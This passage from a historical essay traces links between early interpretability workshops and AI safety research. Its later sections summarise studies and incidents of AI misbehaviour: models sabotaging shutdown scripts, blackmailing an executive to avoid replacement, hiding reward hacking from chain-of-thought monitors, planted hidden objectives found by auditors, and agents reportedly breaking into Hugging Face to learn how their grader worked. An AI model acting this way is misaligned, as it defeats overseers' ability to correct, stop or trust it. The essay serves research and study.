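This is a sound argument against assuming that disclosure always helps, but it concerns how people use information when their interests conflict, so it isn't a reason for a developer to avoid studying her own model. Weller's worry about gaming is more relevant. If a government publishes every detail of a system for predicting crime or fraud, people can use the details to evade it. Both examples suggest limiting who sees which information, which would still allow the inspections that Krakovna and Varshney wanted.

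Weller warned against treating transparency in self-driving cars as an end rather than a means. Engineers might spend years making a car's software understandable when they could have saved more lives by working on safety directly. If the car passed tests like those for aircraft autopilots and accidents were extremely rare, he thought it might make sense to go ahead without full transparency. This is close to LeCun's position in the December debate, although Weller still expected transparency to help people judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as robustness.

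### Whether interpretability is enough

The day after the symposium, Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, who had sat on its panel, spoke at the separate NIPS workshop on safety-critical environments. Her talk was titled *Is interpretability and explainability enough for safe and reliable decision making?* (Saria, 2017). Doshi-Velez, who also spoke there, was more confident about explanation, and *The Role of Explanation in Holding AIs Accountable* (Doshi-Velez, 2017) described it as an essential tool in healthcare. Explanation can be essential without being enough, and Saria's published work suggests that this was roughly her view.

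At the same conference, Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, argued that ordinary predictive models can be dangerous to act on because they depend on how doctors treated past patients. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data is an example. Caruana's answer was to read the model and correct it, while Schulam and Saria wanted to train the model to predict what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment, instead of under the hospital's usual care. If this works, the asthma pattern does no harm even if nobody discovers it. But records can support such predictions only under certain assumptions, in particular that they include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. If doctors treated frail-looking patients differently and nobody recorded frailty, the new model could also be wrong, and a person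 reading it might notice the error.

Saria and Subbaswamy's *Tutorial* (2019) later set out a broader programme based on reliability engineering, which is used to make bridges and nuclear plants safe. They treated reliability as separate from transparency and divided the work into preventing failures, detecting them in use and repairing the system afterwards. In one of their examples, a neural network that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays did well on data from the hospital where researchers had trained it but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. To prevent such failures, they wanted developers to draw a diagram of what causes what in the data, mark the connections likely to differ elsewhere, and fit a model, however complex, that doesn't depend on them.

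To detect failures, they described checking, for each new prediction, whether the model's training data included enough similar cases and whether the model was right about them. In a hospital, if no patient in the records resembles a 97-year-old on a rare drug, or if the model was wrong about 20 of the 50 most similar patients, a doctor should decide instead. This is a more exact version of Varshney's safe fail. He had warned that a model's confidence means little in regions where it had no training data.

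None of these measures requires anyone to understand the model, so Saria and Subbaswamy make a good case that interpretability is not sufficient for safety and not always the best place to start. But their preventive method needs someone to anticipate what will change. The pneumonia team and Varshney's IBM team each found an unexpected problem by reading rules. The check on similar patients would have missed the asthma fault, because the records contained plenty of asthma patients and the model predicted their survival correctly.

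### Audits of models with planted faults

Krakovna's proposals stayed mostly untested for years. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) described the hopes that Olah, by then at OpenAI, had for what people now call auditing games, in which some researchers give a model a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, replied in a later review that he would like to know how the auditors had done. He doubted that anyone could understand powerful systems this way. He wrote that neuroscientists can't easily recover people's concepts from the wiring of a brain, even when other people grasp those concepts easily. Go players had learned a lot from watching superhuman programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them.

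Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported an answer to Filan's question in 2025. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, an extreme case of relying on a quirk of training.

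Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model, and three of them found the hidden objective. Some investigators used a sparse autoencoder, a method for splitting a network's internal values into features that people can often recognise. Others searched the training data or used trick prompts to expose the objective. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, so the comparison can't show how much access to the internals helped. With only four teams, the result may also be partly due to luck.

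A larger test followed in 2026. AuditBench consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it doesn't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some methods that worked well in isolation helped the agent little. By the measure that Krakovna's definition needs, interpretability has so far added less than its supporters hoped. However, planted faults only approximate those that arise by accident, and a model better at concealment might evade varied prompts before it could evade an inspection of its internals.

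Researchers have had more success with her idea of searching for a particular concept, at least for deception. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained a simple model to detect deception from the internal values of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3. They tested it on situations unlike those in its training, including one where Llama concealed insider trading. The detector's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, it detected 95–99% of deceptive answers.

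Even that detector would be hard to use if deception is rare. Suppose 100 answers in a million are deceptive. The detector would catch at least 95 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The researchers considered it too weak to be a robust defence. People can also illustrate deception with plenty of text. Researchers seem to have studied off switches and irreversible damage much less in this way.

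### Tests of shutdown

Most research on shutdown has observed what models do. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models easy mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could find and rewrite the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also instructed it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

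Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models sabotaged the shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority, since a shutdown would stop them finishing the problems. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting, and it was mostly about completing the task. When they told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped in both Gemini and o3. Both researchers specialise in studying the internals of neural networks, but here they needed only the written reasoning and a clearer prompt.

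This weakens the claim that the models were trying to survive but doesn't rule it out. In later experiments, Palisade found that some models sabotaged the shutdown even when told not to interfere, in one case in up to 97% of runs. Small changes in wording had large effects. The models were even less likely to comply when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions. A hospital that wants to be able to stop a system has reason to worry whether the model wants to survive or is too intent on finishing its task, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions might fix the second problem without fixing the first. Krakovna's proposal would help identify the cause. If researchers could change what a model represents about being switched off without changing what it represents about the task, they could see which one leads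 to the sabotage.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models control of an invented company's email account, where messages revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. In a variant that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Staged tests are therefore hard to interpret when models recognise them. The comparison also depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it computed.

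### What models write about reward hacking

Many language models now write out a line of reasoning before they answer, so researchers can study Krakovna's question about how an agent explains its reward hacking. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

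They also trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a high reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Someone who relied on its reasoning to detect reward hacking in those five settings would have missed nearly all of it.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that stated reasoning could be much more useful. While learning to write software, a model they studied had found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as making the program quit before the tests ran. It often wrote openly that it meant to cheat. Another language model caught 95% of the hacks when given both the reasoning and the actions, but 60% when given only the actions.

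The two results probably differ because of how much the model needs to write. It can follow a hint to answer C without writing anything about it, but cheating on a programming test takes several steps, which the model plans in its written reasoning. If this is right, people can rely on stated reasoning more to reveal elaborate misbehaviour than simple shortcuts, which is fortunate because elaborate misbehaviour is usually worse.

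In July 2026, a serious case occurred outside a planned experiment. According to Krakovna, agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the program grading their evaluation worked. About a thousand of them coordinated the attack on an improvised message board. Their messages left evidence of their plans, but such evidence can prevent an attack only if somebody reads it in time.

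Developers can also destroy this source of evidence by trying to improve it. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about cheating, it cheated less at first. With further training, it again cheated at a high rate but no longer wrote about it, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

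## How much of a presence safety researchers gained

As far as the programmes of the four meetings show, Krakovna gave the only talk mainly about long-term safety. The records mostly support the sceptical view that safety was a minor topic and that the demand for these meetings came from hospitals, courts and laboratories. A more hopeful view is that the talk was a breakthrough, because it gave safety researchers a hearing at a mainstream event from the people who knew most about looking inside models. Safety and interpretability researchers did have some real connections, several of them older than the symposium.

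### Papers and people

The four meetings listed 89 papers. Neither "safe" nor "safety" appears in any of the 58 titles in the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, the Sydney index by Kim and colleagues and the Long Beach proceedings. For the 31 Barcelona papers, *#NIPS2016* has abstracts instead of titles, and at least 26 of the abstracts don't mention safety.

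The people in this table had either co-founded the Future of Life Institute or held one of its grants for AI safety research.

| Meeting | Papers listed | Papers that name safety | People with a link to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHI 2016 | 24 | 0 (titles) | Liang, invited speaker; Krakovna, author |
| NIPS workshop 2016 | 31 | 0 in at least 26 (abstracts) | Krakovna, author |
| WHI 2017 | 9 | 0 (titles) | Weller, organiser, author and panel moderator |
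| NIPS symposium 2017 | 25 | 0 (titles) | Krakovna, speaker |

Krakovna and Weller wrote three of the 89 papers, two of which were versions of the same paper. The indexes list titles without authors, so other people with similar links to AI safety may have contributed. Attendance is even harder to establish, because almost 6,000 people came to NIPS in 2016 and the programmes don't record who attended each workshop.

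This count is generous in including Liang and Weller, who worked mostly on ordinary machine learning, but it leaves out Varshney, who advocated for near-term safety among the WHI organisers from the start. Only long-term safety was brought in from outside.

Counting words also misses some relevant work. *Predict Responsibly*, from Long Beach, is about models that learn to pass difficult cases to a person, much like Varshney's "safe fail". One of the Barcelona papers estimated how much an agent playing Atari games relies on its memory. Its method measures how much an agent's past helps to predict its next action, then uses this to calculate the least memory that any agent behaving in this way must have. The estimate varied sharply across 49 games. Someone worried about agents with hidden plans might well want such a measure, but its stated purpose in the abstract is to help understand and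 improve learning algorithms.

Clearly more of the papers were about medicine and science than about worries over future AI. Titles from the first WHI mention breast scans, a clock-drawing test and the decoding of brain activity. Those from Long Beach mention health insurance claims, the retina and stress in plants.

### What the organisers asked for

The abstract for the 2016 NIPS workshop *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems* lists eight topics, from deep learning to causality. Nearly all are methods, and none is safety. The call for the following year's NIPS symposium in Long Beach lists nine topics, including "Safe AI and AI Ethics". This apparent gain for safety researchers was probably part of a general broadening, since the organisers also added several other fields, including social science and human-computer interaction. The symposium's abstract says that these subjects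 are deeply related but that people often consider them in isolation. The organisers left no public account of why they chose to include safety, so it is also possible that somebody asked them to.

The call for ICML's 2017 *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* lists ten topics. Safety is not named among them, but two are closely related to it. One is interpretability in reinforcement learning, which trains agents to pursue a reward, and the other is verifying and debugging systems. The organisers also wrote that decision makers need interpretable models if predictions are to be "safely used". This is a near-term safety concern, and they treated it as an ordinary reason for wanting interpretability.

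If many researchers were working on both interpretability and AI safety in 2017, few of them seem to have accepted the invitation to send papers to NIPS in Long Beach.

### What the safety grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute started funding safety research in 2015, mainly with money from Elon Musk. According to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, it awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round, an average of about $176,000 each. The institute expected most projects to begin by September 2015, nine months before the first WHI, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. So Liang and Weller had safety funding before they appeared at these workshops.

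Liang's grant was for $255,160. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project to make systems predictable when conditions change. Liang wanted to train models that would work under any of a family of conditions, to recover the underlying reasons for a prediction from limited data, and to detect failures while a system is running. Interpretability is not in the title or the original summary, but the institute counted his talk at the first WHI among the grant's activities.

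The paper he presented there describes a system that answers only if every model that fits its training data gives the same answer. Suppose two rules both fit a hospital's records perfectly. One predicts danger when a patient's temperature is above 39 °C and the other when the pulse is above 120. For a patient with a temperature of 40 °C and a pulse of 130, the rules agree and the system answers. If the pulse is 80, they disagree and it gives no answer. As long as one of the candidate rules is correct, the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may often give none. Liang's group tried the method on questions about American geography. The method makes a system safer but no easier to understand, which is probably why it fitted a safety grant better than an interpretability workshop.

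In a later interview on the same page, which has more to do with interpretability, Liang said that average accuracy "is not a good interface for AI safety", because nobody knows what to do with a system that is right 80% of the time. His group was also tracing predictions back to the training data with *influence functions*, which estimate how much a single training example affects a prediction. Suppose a simple model predicts a patient's stay in hospital as the average of four earlier stays of 3, 4, 5 and 28 days. It predicts 10 days, but would predict 4 without the last record, so that record adds 6 days. Retraining a deep network without each example in turn would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the change from how the model's errors respond to small changes in its parameters.

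Liang did this work with Pang Wei Koh, whom Kim and colleagues list as an invited speaker at WHI 2017. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* later cited Koh and Liang's paper as an example of research on safe AI. This is the strongest link between safety funding and the interpretability workshops. But doctors and engineers also had many reasons to want influence functions, such as finding mislabelled records, and Liang expected uses in medicine and business.

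According to *AI Researcher Adrian Weller* (Kumar, 2016), Weller's $50,000 grant paid for a one-year study of AI agents that police other AI agents and report bad behaviour, perhaps by setting traps for them. The study was unrelated to interpretability, so the grant is not evidence that a safety funder sent him to WHI 2017.

In 2017, Liang received a much larger grant. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $1,337,600 over four years for him and three graduate students to work on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Its aims for this and similar grants were to train younger researchers, make technical progress, and further establish "AI safety research as a field". Open Philanthropy was deliberately trying to bring safety into mainstream machine learning, but it did so by paying respected researchers, and the grant's stated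 aims do not mention interpretability or its workshops.

Safety researchers also had their own workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which competed with the interpretability workshops for their time. It took place on the same day as the first WHI, and Liang took part in both. It was held again on the day of the Barcelona workshop, and NIPS lists Liang and Weller among its organisers, so two of the people most likely to speak for safety at the interpretability workshop were busy elsewhere.

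### Krakovna's paper of 2016

Krakovna had been a contact for the Future of Life Institute since at least 2015, so she was already involved in AI safety when she submitted a paper to the first WHI. She wrote it at Harvard with Doshi-Velez. *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (2016) combined a network that is hard to interpret with a simpler model that people can inspect.

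A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, that sums up what it has read so far. They used a common type called an LSTM (long short-term memory). A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is an older and simpler way to handle sequences. It assumes that the process behind the sequence is always in one of a few states, and it consists mainly of two tables. One gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state, and the other gives the chance that each state produces a given character. To predict the next character y, it calculates

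P(y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ · Tᵢⱼ · P(y | j),

where pᵢ is the probability that the process is now in state i, Tᵢⱼ is the chance of moving from i to j, and P(y | j) is the chance that state j produces y.

Suppose a model has only two states, "inside a word" and "between words", and gives a probability of 0.8 to currently being inside a word. The probability of moving from there to "between words" is 0.3, and the probability of staying between words is 0.1. If only the "between words" state produces spaces, and does so with probability 0.9, the probability that the next character is a space is (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) × 0.9, or about 0.23. This calculation is easy to follow, but a real HMM's states don't come with names, so researchers have to work out what each one does.

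Krakovna and Doshi-Velez combined HMMs and LSTMs in three ways. In one, they trained an LSTM as usual and then fitted a 20-state HMM to its internal values to explain the LSTM. In their main version, they trained the HMM first and passed its state probabilities to the last layer of a small LSTM, which then had to learn only what the HMM had missed. They also trained the two together, which took about ten times as long.

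They tested the models on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works, the Linux source code, and a standard collection of English text. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct character, so values closer to zero are better. The table shows some results for the version in which the HMM came first.

| Model | Shakespeare | Linux code |
|---|---|---|
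| HMM with 10 states | −2.69 | −2.76 |
| LSTM with 5 hidden values | −2.41 | −2.54 |
| Both together (5 values, 10 states) | −2.30 | −2.33 |
| LSTM with 20 hidden values | −2.03 | −1.88 |
| Both together (20 values, 10 states) | −2.05 | −1.87 |

On Shakespeare, adding the HMM to the smallest LSTM raised the typical probability of the correct character from about 9% to 10%. With a larger LSTM, the advantage disappeared. Part of the gain came from the combined model having more parameters. An LSTM with 10 hidden values and 2,130 parameters scored −2.23, slightly better than the −2.26 of a combined model with 2,165. Adding the HMM therefore didn't improve predictions for a given number of parameters, but it left a smaller network to interpret, next to a part that people could already read.

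To see what the models had learned, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured each character by the HMM's state. On Shakespeare, one state marked spaces, another punctuation and the ends of words, and a third some of the vowels. On the Linux code, the HMM and the LSTM learned different things about spaces and comments. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also trained small decision trees to predict single hidden values from the preceding characters, and found that most of the ten values in one model tracked comment symbols. If so many values track the same thing, people may not learn much by reading them one by one.

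The two researchers' evidence for interpretability was that they looked at the colours and recognised patterns. Nobody tested whether the pictures helped anyone else understand the model. A few months later, Doshi-Velez and Kim criticised a similar standard as "you'll know it when you see it".

For the Barcelona workshop, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez revised the paper and added medical data, where the task was to predict heartbeats from six signals such as an electrocardiogram. The combination helped even less there, and predictions from the HMM alone, which is the readable part, were almost no worse. On a single patient, the combination scored −0.33 at best and the HMM alone scored −0.34. When they trained on 15 patients and tested on five others, every method scored −0.54 with the original measurements.

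Neither version of the paper mentions safety. The stated motives are that health workers are reluctant to let an opaque system make crucial decisions, and that networks make strange mistakes, as when Google Photos labelled African Americans as gorillas in 2015. Krakovna, a safety researcher, may have chosen the topic with long-term risks in mind, but she did not use the paper to promote long-term safety.

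### Krakovna's two reports from NIPS

Krakovna wrote reports on NIPS for people interested in AI safety in both 2016 and 2017. In the first, *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016), she was happy to find a lot of safety-related content. She listed the interpretability workshop and a symposium on machine learning and the law as events on near-term safety, then recommended papers relevant to long-term safety. Of the six from that year's NIPS, two came from the main conference, three from Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, and one from a workshop on deep reinforcement learning. None came from the interpretability workshop, and she also left out her own paper.

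Most of her choices were related to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by observing what they do. The Barcelona workshop had a paper on this technique, meant to give more readable descriptions of what a machine had learned from demonstrations, but she did not pick it. The paper's test case was finding a path for a robot, so she may have considered it too far from the problem of giving advanced systems the right goals.

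Lipton was lead author on one of the six papers, which describes an agent that learns to estimate how likely a situation is to end in catastrophe within a certain number of steps, so that it does not forget its past disasters and repeat them. He also commented on a draft of Krakovna's report, which appeared on his blog as well. Lipton, the best-known critic of imprecise talk about interpretability, was therefore already in touch with safety researchers through work unrelated to interpretability.

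At the end of the report, Krakovna hoped for more varied safety material at the next NIPS, and she supplied some of it herself with her talk in Long Beach. She also wrote *Deep Safety*, the Future of Life Institute's report on the 2017 conference. In it she still counted the symposium's closing debate as near-term safety, but described her talk separately, under the heading "Interpretability for AI safety". Long-term safety came up at the symposium because one speaker raised it, not because the organisers had redefined the subject.

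In December 2017, Krakovna thought that near-term safety was "now mainstream" and that long-term safety was slowly getting there. She had co-founded the institute that published the report, so she had reason to be hopeful. But she could point to several long-term safety papers that the main conference had chosen for oral or short "spotlight" presentations, and to a workshop on aligned AI. Most of that work was on reinforcement learning and on inferring people's goals. These subjects seem to have given safety researchers more of a presence at NIPS than interpretability did.

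Her report also contains the clearest sign that someone wanted to recruit interpretability researchers. She mentioned a new grant programme at the institute for anyone interested in "applying the interpretability hammer to the safety nail", but this appeal came after the last of the four meetings.

### The workshop on safety-critical environments

The day after the symposium, a separate workshop in Long Beach had both interpretability and safety in its title, but its main areas all belonged to near-term safety. *Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments* lists them as healthcare, autonomous systems, and complaints and liability in industries that rely on data. The organisers, Tosi, Vellido and Álvarez (2017), introduced the workshop in *Opening remarks*.

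The accepted papers had a similar emphasis. One presented a way to learn sepsis treatment policies that doctors could read and compare with their own. Another, *Beyond Sparsity*, described a way to train a deep network so that a small decision tree can closely imitate it. Besides Saria and Doshi-Velez, the speakers included Weller, whose invited talk had the same title as his talk in Sydney (Weller, 2017).

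The programme also lists Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. He was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that presented long-term worries such as reward hacking and harmful side effects as practical research problems. His presence would have given the workshop a prominent advocate of long-term safety. But the conference's entry, *Invited talk 6* (Amodei, 2017), gives only his name, without a title, summary or recording. It shows that the organisers scheduled him, but not what his subject was or whether he spoke, since workshop programmes often change at the last minute, as NIPS had warned readers of its workshop book a year earlier.

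*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a discussion in July, reports that Amodei wanted more research on transparency, meaning how a system arrives at its answers. He thought such work was useful in the short run but even more useful in the long run, so companies would tend to invest too little in it. He also thought that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, because researchers can then check their ideas against results. On this view, a safety researcher has good reason to attend a workshop on medical models, but the summary does not mention any plan to do so.

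### What each group took from the other

Citations are more direct evidence of influence than attendance. In the opening paragraph of their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, along with Varshney and Alemzadeh, for the claim that people increasingly want systems to be safe as well as accurate. They later list safety as one of five kinds of incompleteness. Safety researchers' concerns had therefore reached two of the most influential people at the workshops by February 2017. However, the citation supports a passing remark that their argument doesn't depend on. Doshi-Velez and Kim also cite Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on dangerous superhuman AI, but only on discrimination.

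Krakovna's own paper provides good evidence of influence in the other direction. The version for the first WHI describes various aspects of understanding a model without any general scheme. By November, she and Doshi-Velez were citing Lipton's paper from that workshop, dividing the subject into transparency and post-hoc interpretability as he did, and placing their own method under transparency. They also cited a second WHI paper as an example of post-hoc explanation. Evidently, something Krakovna learned at the workshop or from its proceedings changed how she described her work.

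An AI safety reading group in Cambridge reportedly discussed Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper in 2018. That would show that some safety researchers read work from this circle, but it would not show what they did with it.

Safety researchers had been interested in transparency for years, as MIRI's 2013 essay shows. In January 2017, a month after the Barcelona workshop, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* mapped over a hundred research topics. Under "Monitoring", it lists "Interpretability of Blackboxes" next to entries on transparent reinforcement learners and detailed audit trails. Krakovna was one of 15 people who gave feedback on it. Its author, Richard Mallah, wrote that he had borrowed heavily from two MIRI research agendas, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and from an earlier Future of Life Institute document. All four came from people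 already concerned with AI safety, so interpretability's place in their plans did not depend on the workshops.

### Where today's safety research on interpretability came from

Many people now study the insides of neural networks because they worry about dangerous AI. The evidence, much of it circumstantial, suggests that this work owes more to Chris Olah and his colleagues, whose research developed largely separately, than to the four meetings.

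Olah co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared two days before the first WHI. On the day of that workshop, he was an invited speaker at the parallel ICML workshop on visualising deep networks. A month before the Long Beach symposium, he and two colleagues published *Feature Visualization* in the online journal *Distill*. The article explains how to generate images that show what parts of a network respond to. He later moved to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, which he co-founded with Amodei and others. He coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and many researchers in that field took it up because they worried about AI risk. The history of this work from 2016 to the present can be told without mentioning any of the four meetings.

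Similar methods are poor evidence that later safety work drew on the workshop papers. One of the Barcelona papers used probing to find out what information a network kept about a tweet, such as its length or whether it contained a hashtag. Apollo Research's deception detector relies on the same basic idea. But several groups developed probing at about the same time, and it is simple enough for people to invent more than once. A researcher in 2017 could also have learned a method from many other sources, since Doshi-Velez and Kim found more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability from the five years before their paper.

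Influence functions provide a more definite connection. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, adapted them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters to find which training documents contributed to a given answer. Among other things, they wanted to know where a model's statements about not wanting to be shut down came from. They built on work by Koh and Liang, one of whom had spoken at each WHI. But Koh and Liang had published the method at the main ICML conference in 2017, where their paper won a best-paper award, so safety researchers would almost certainly have come across it without the workshop.
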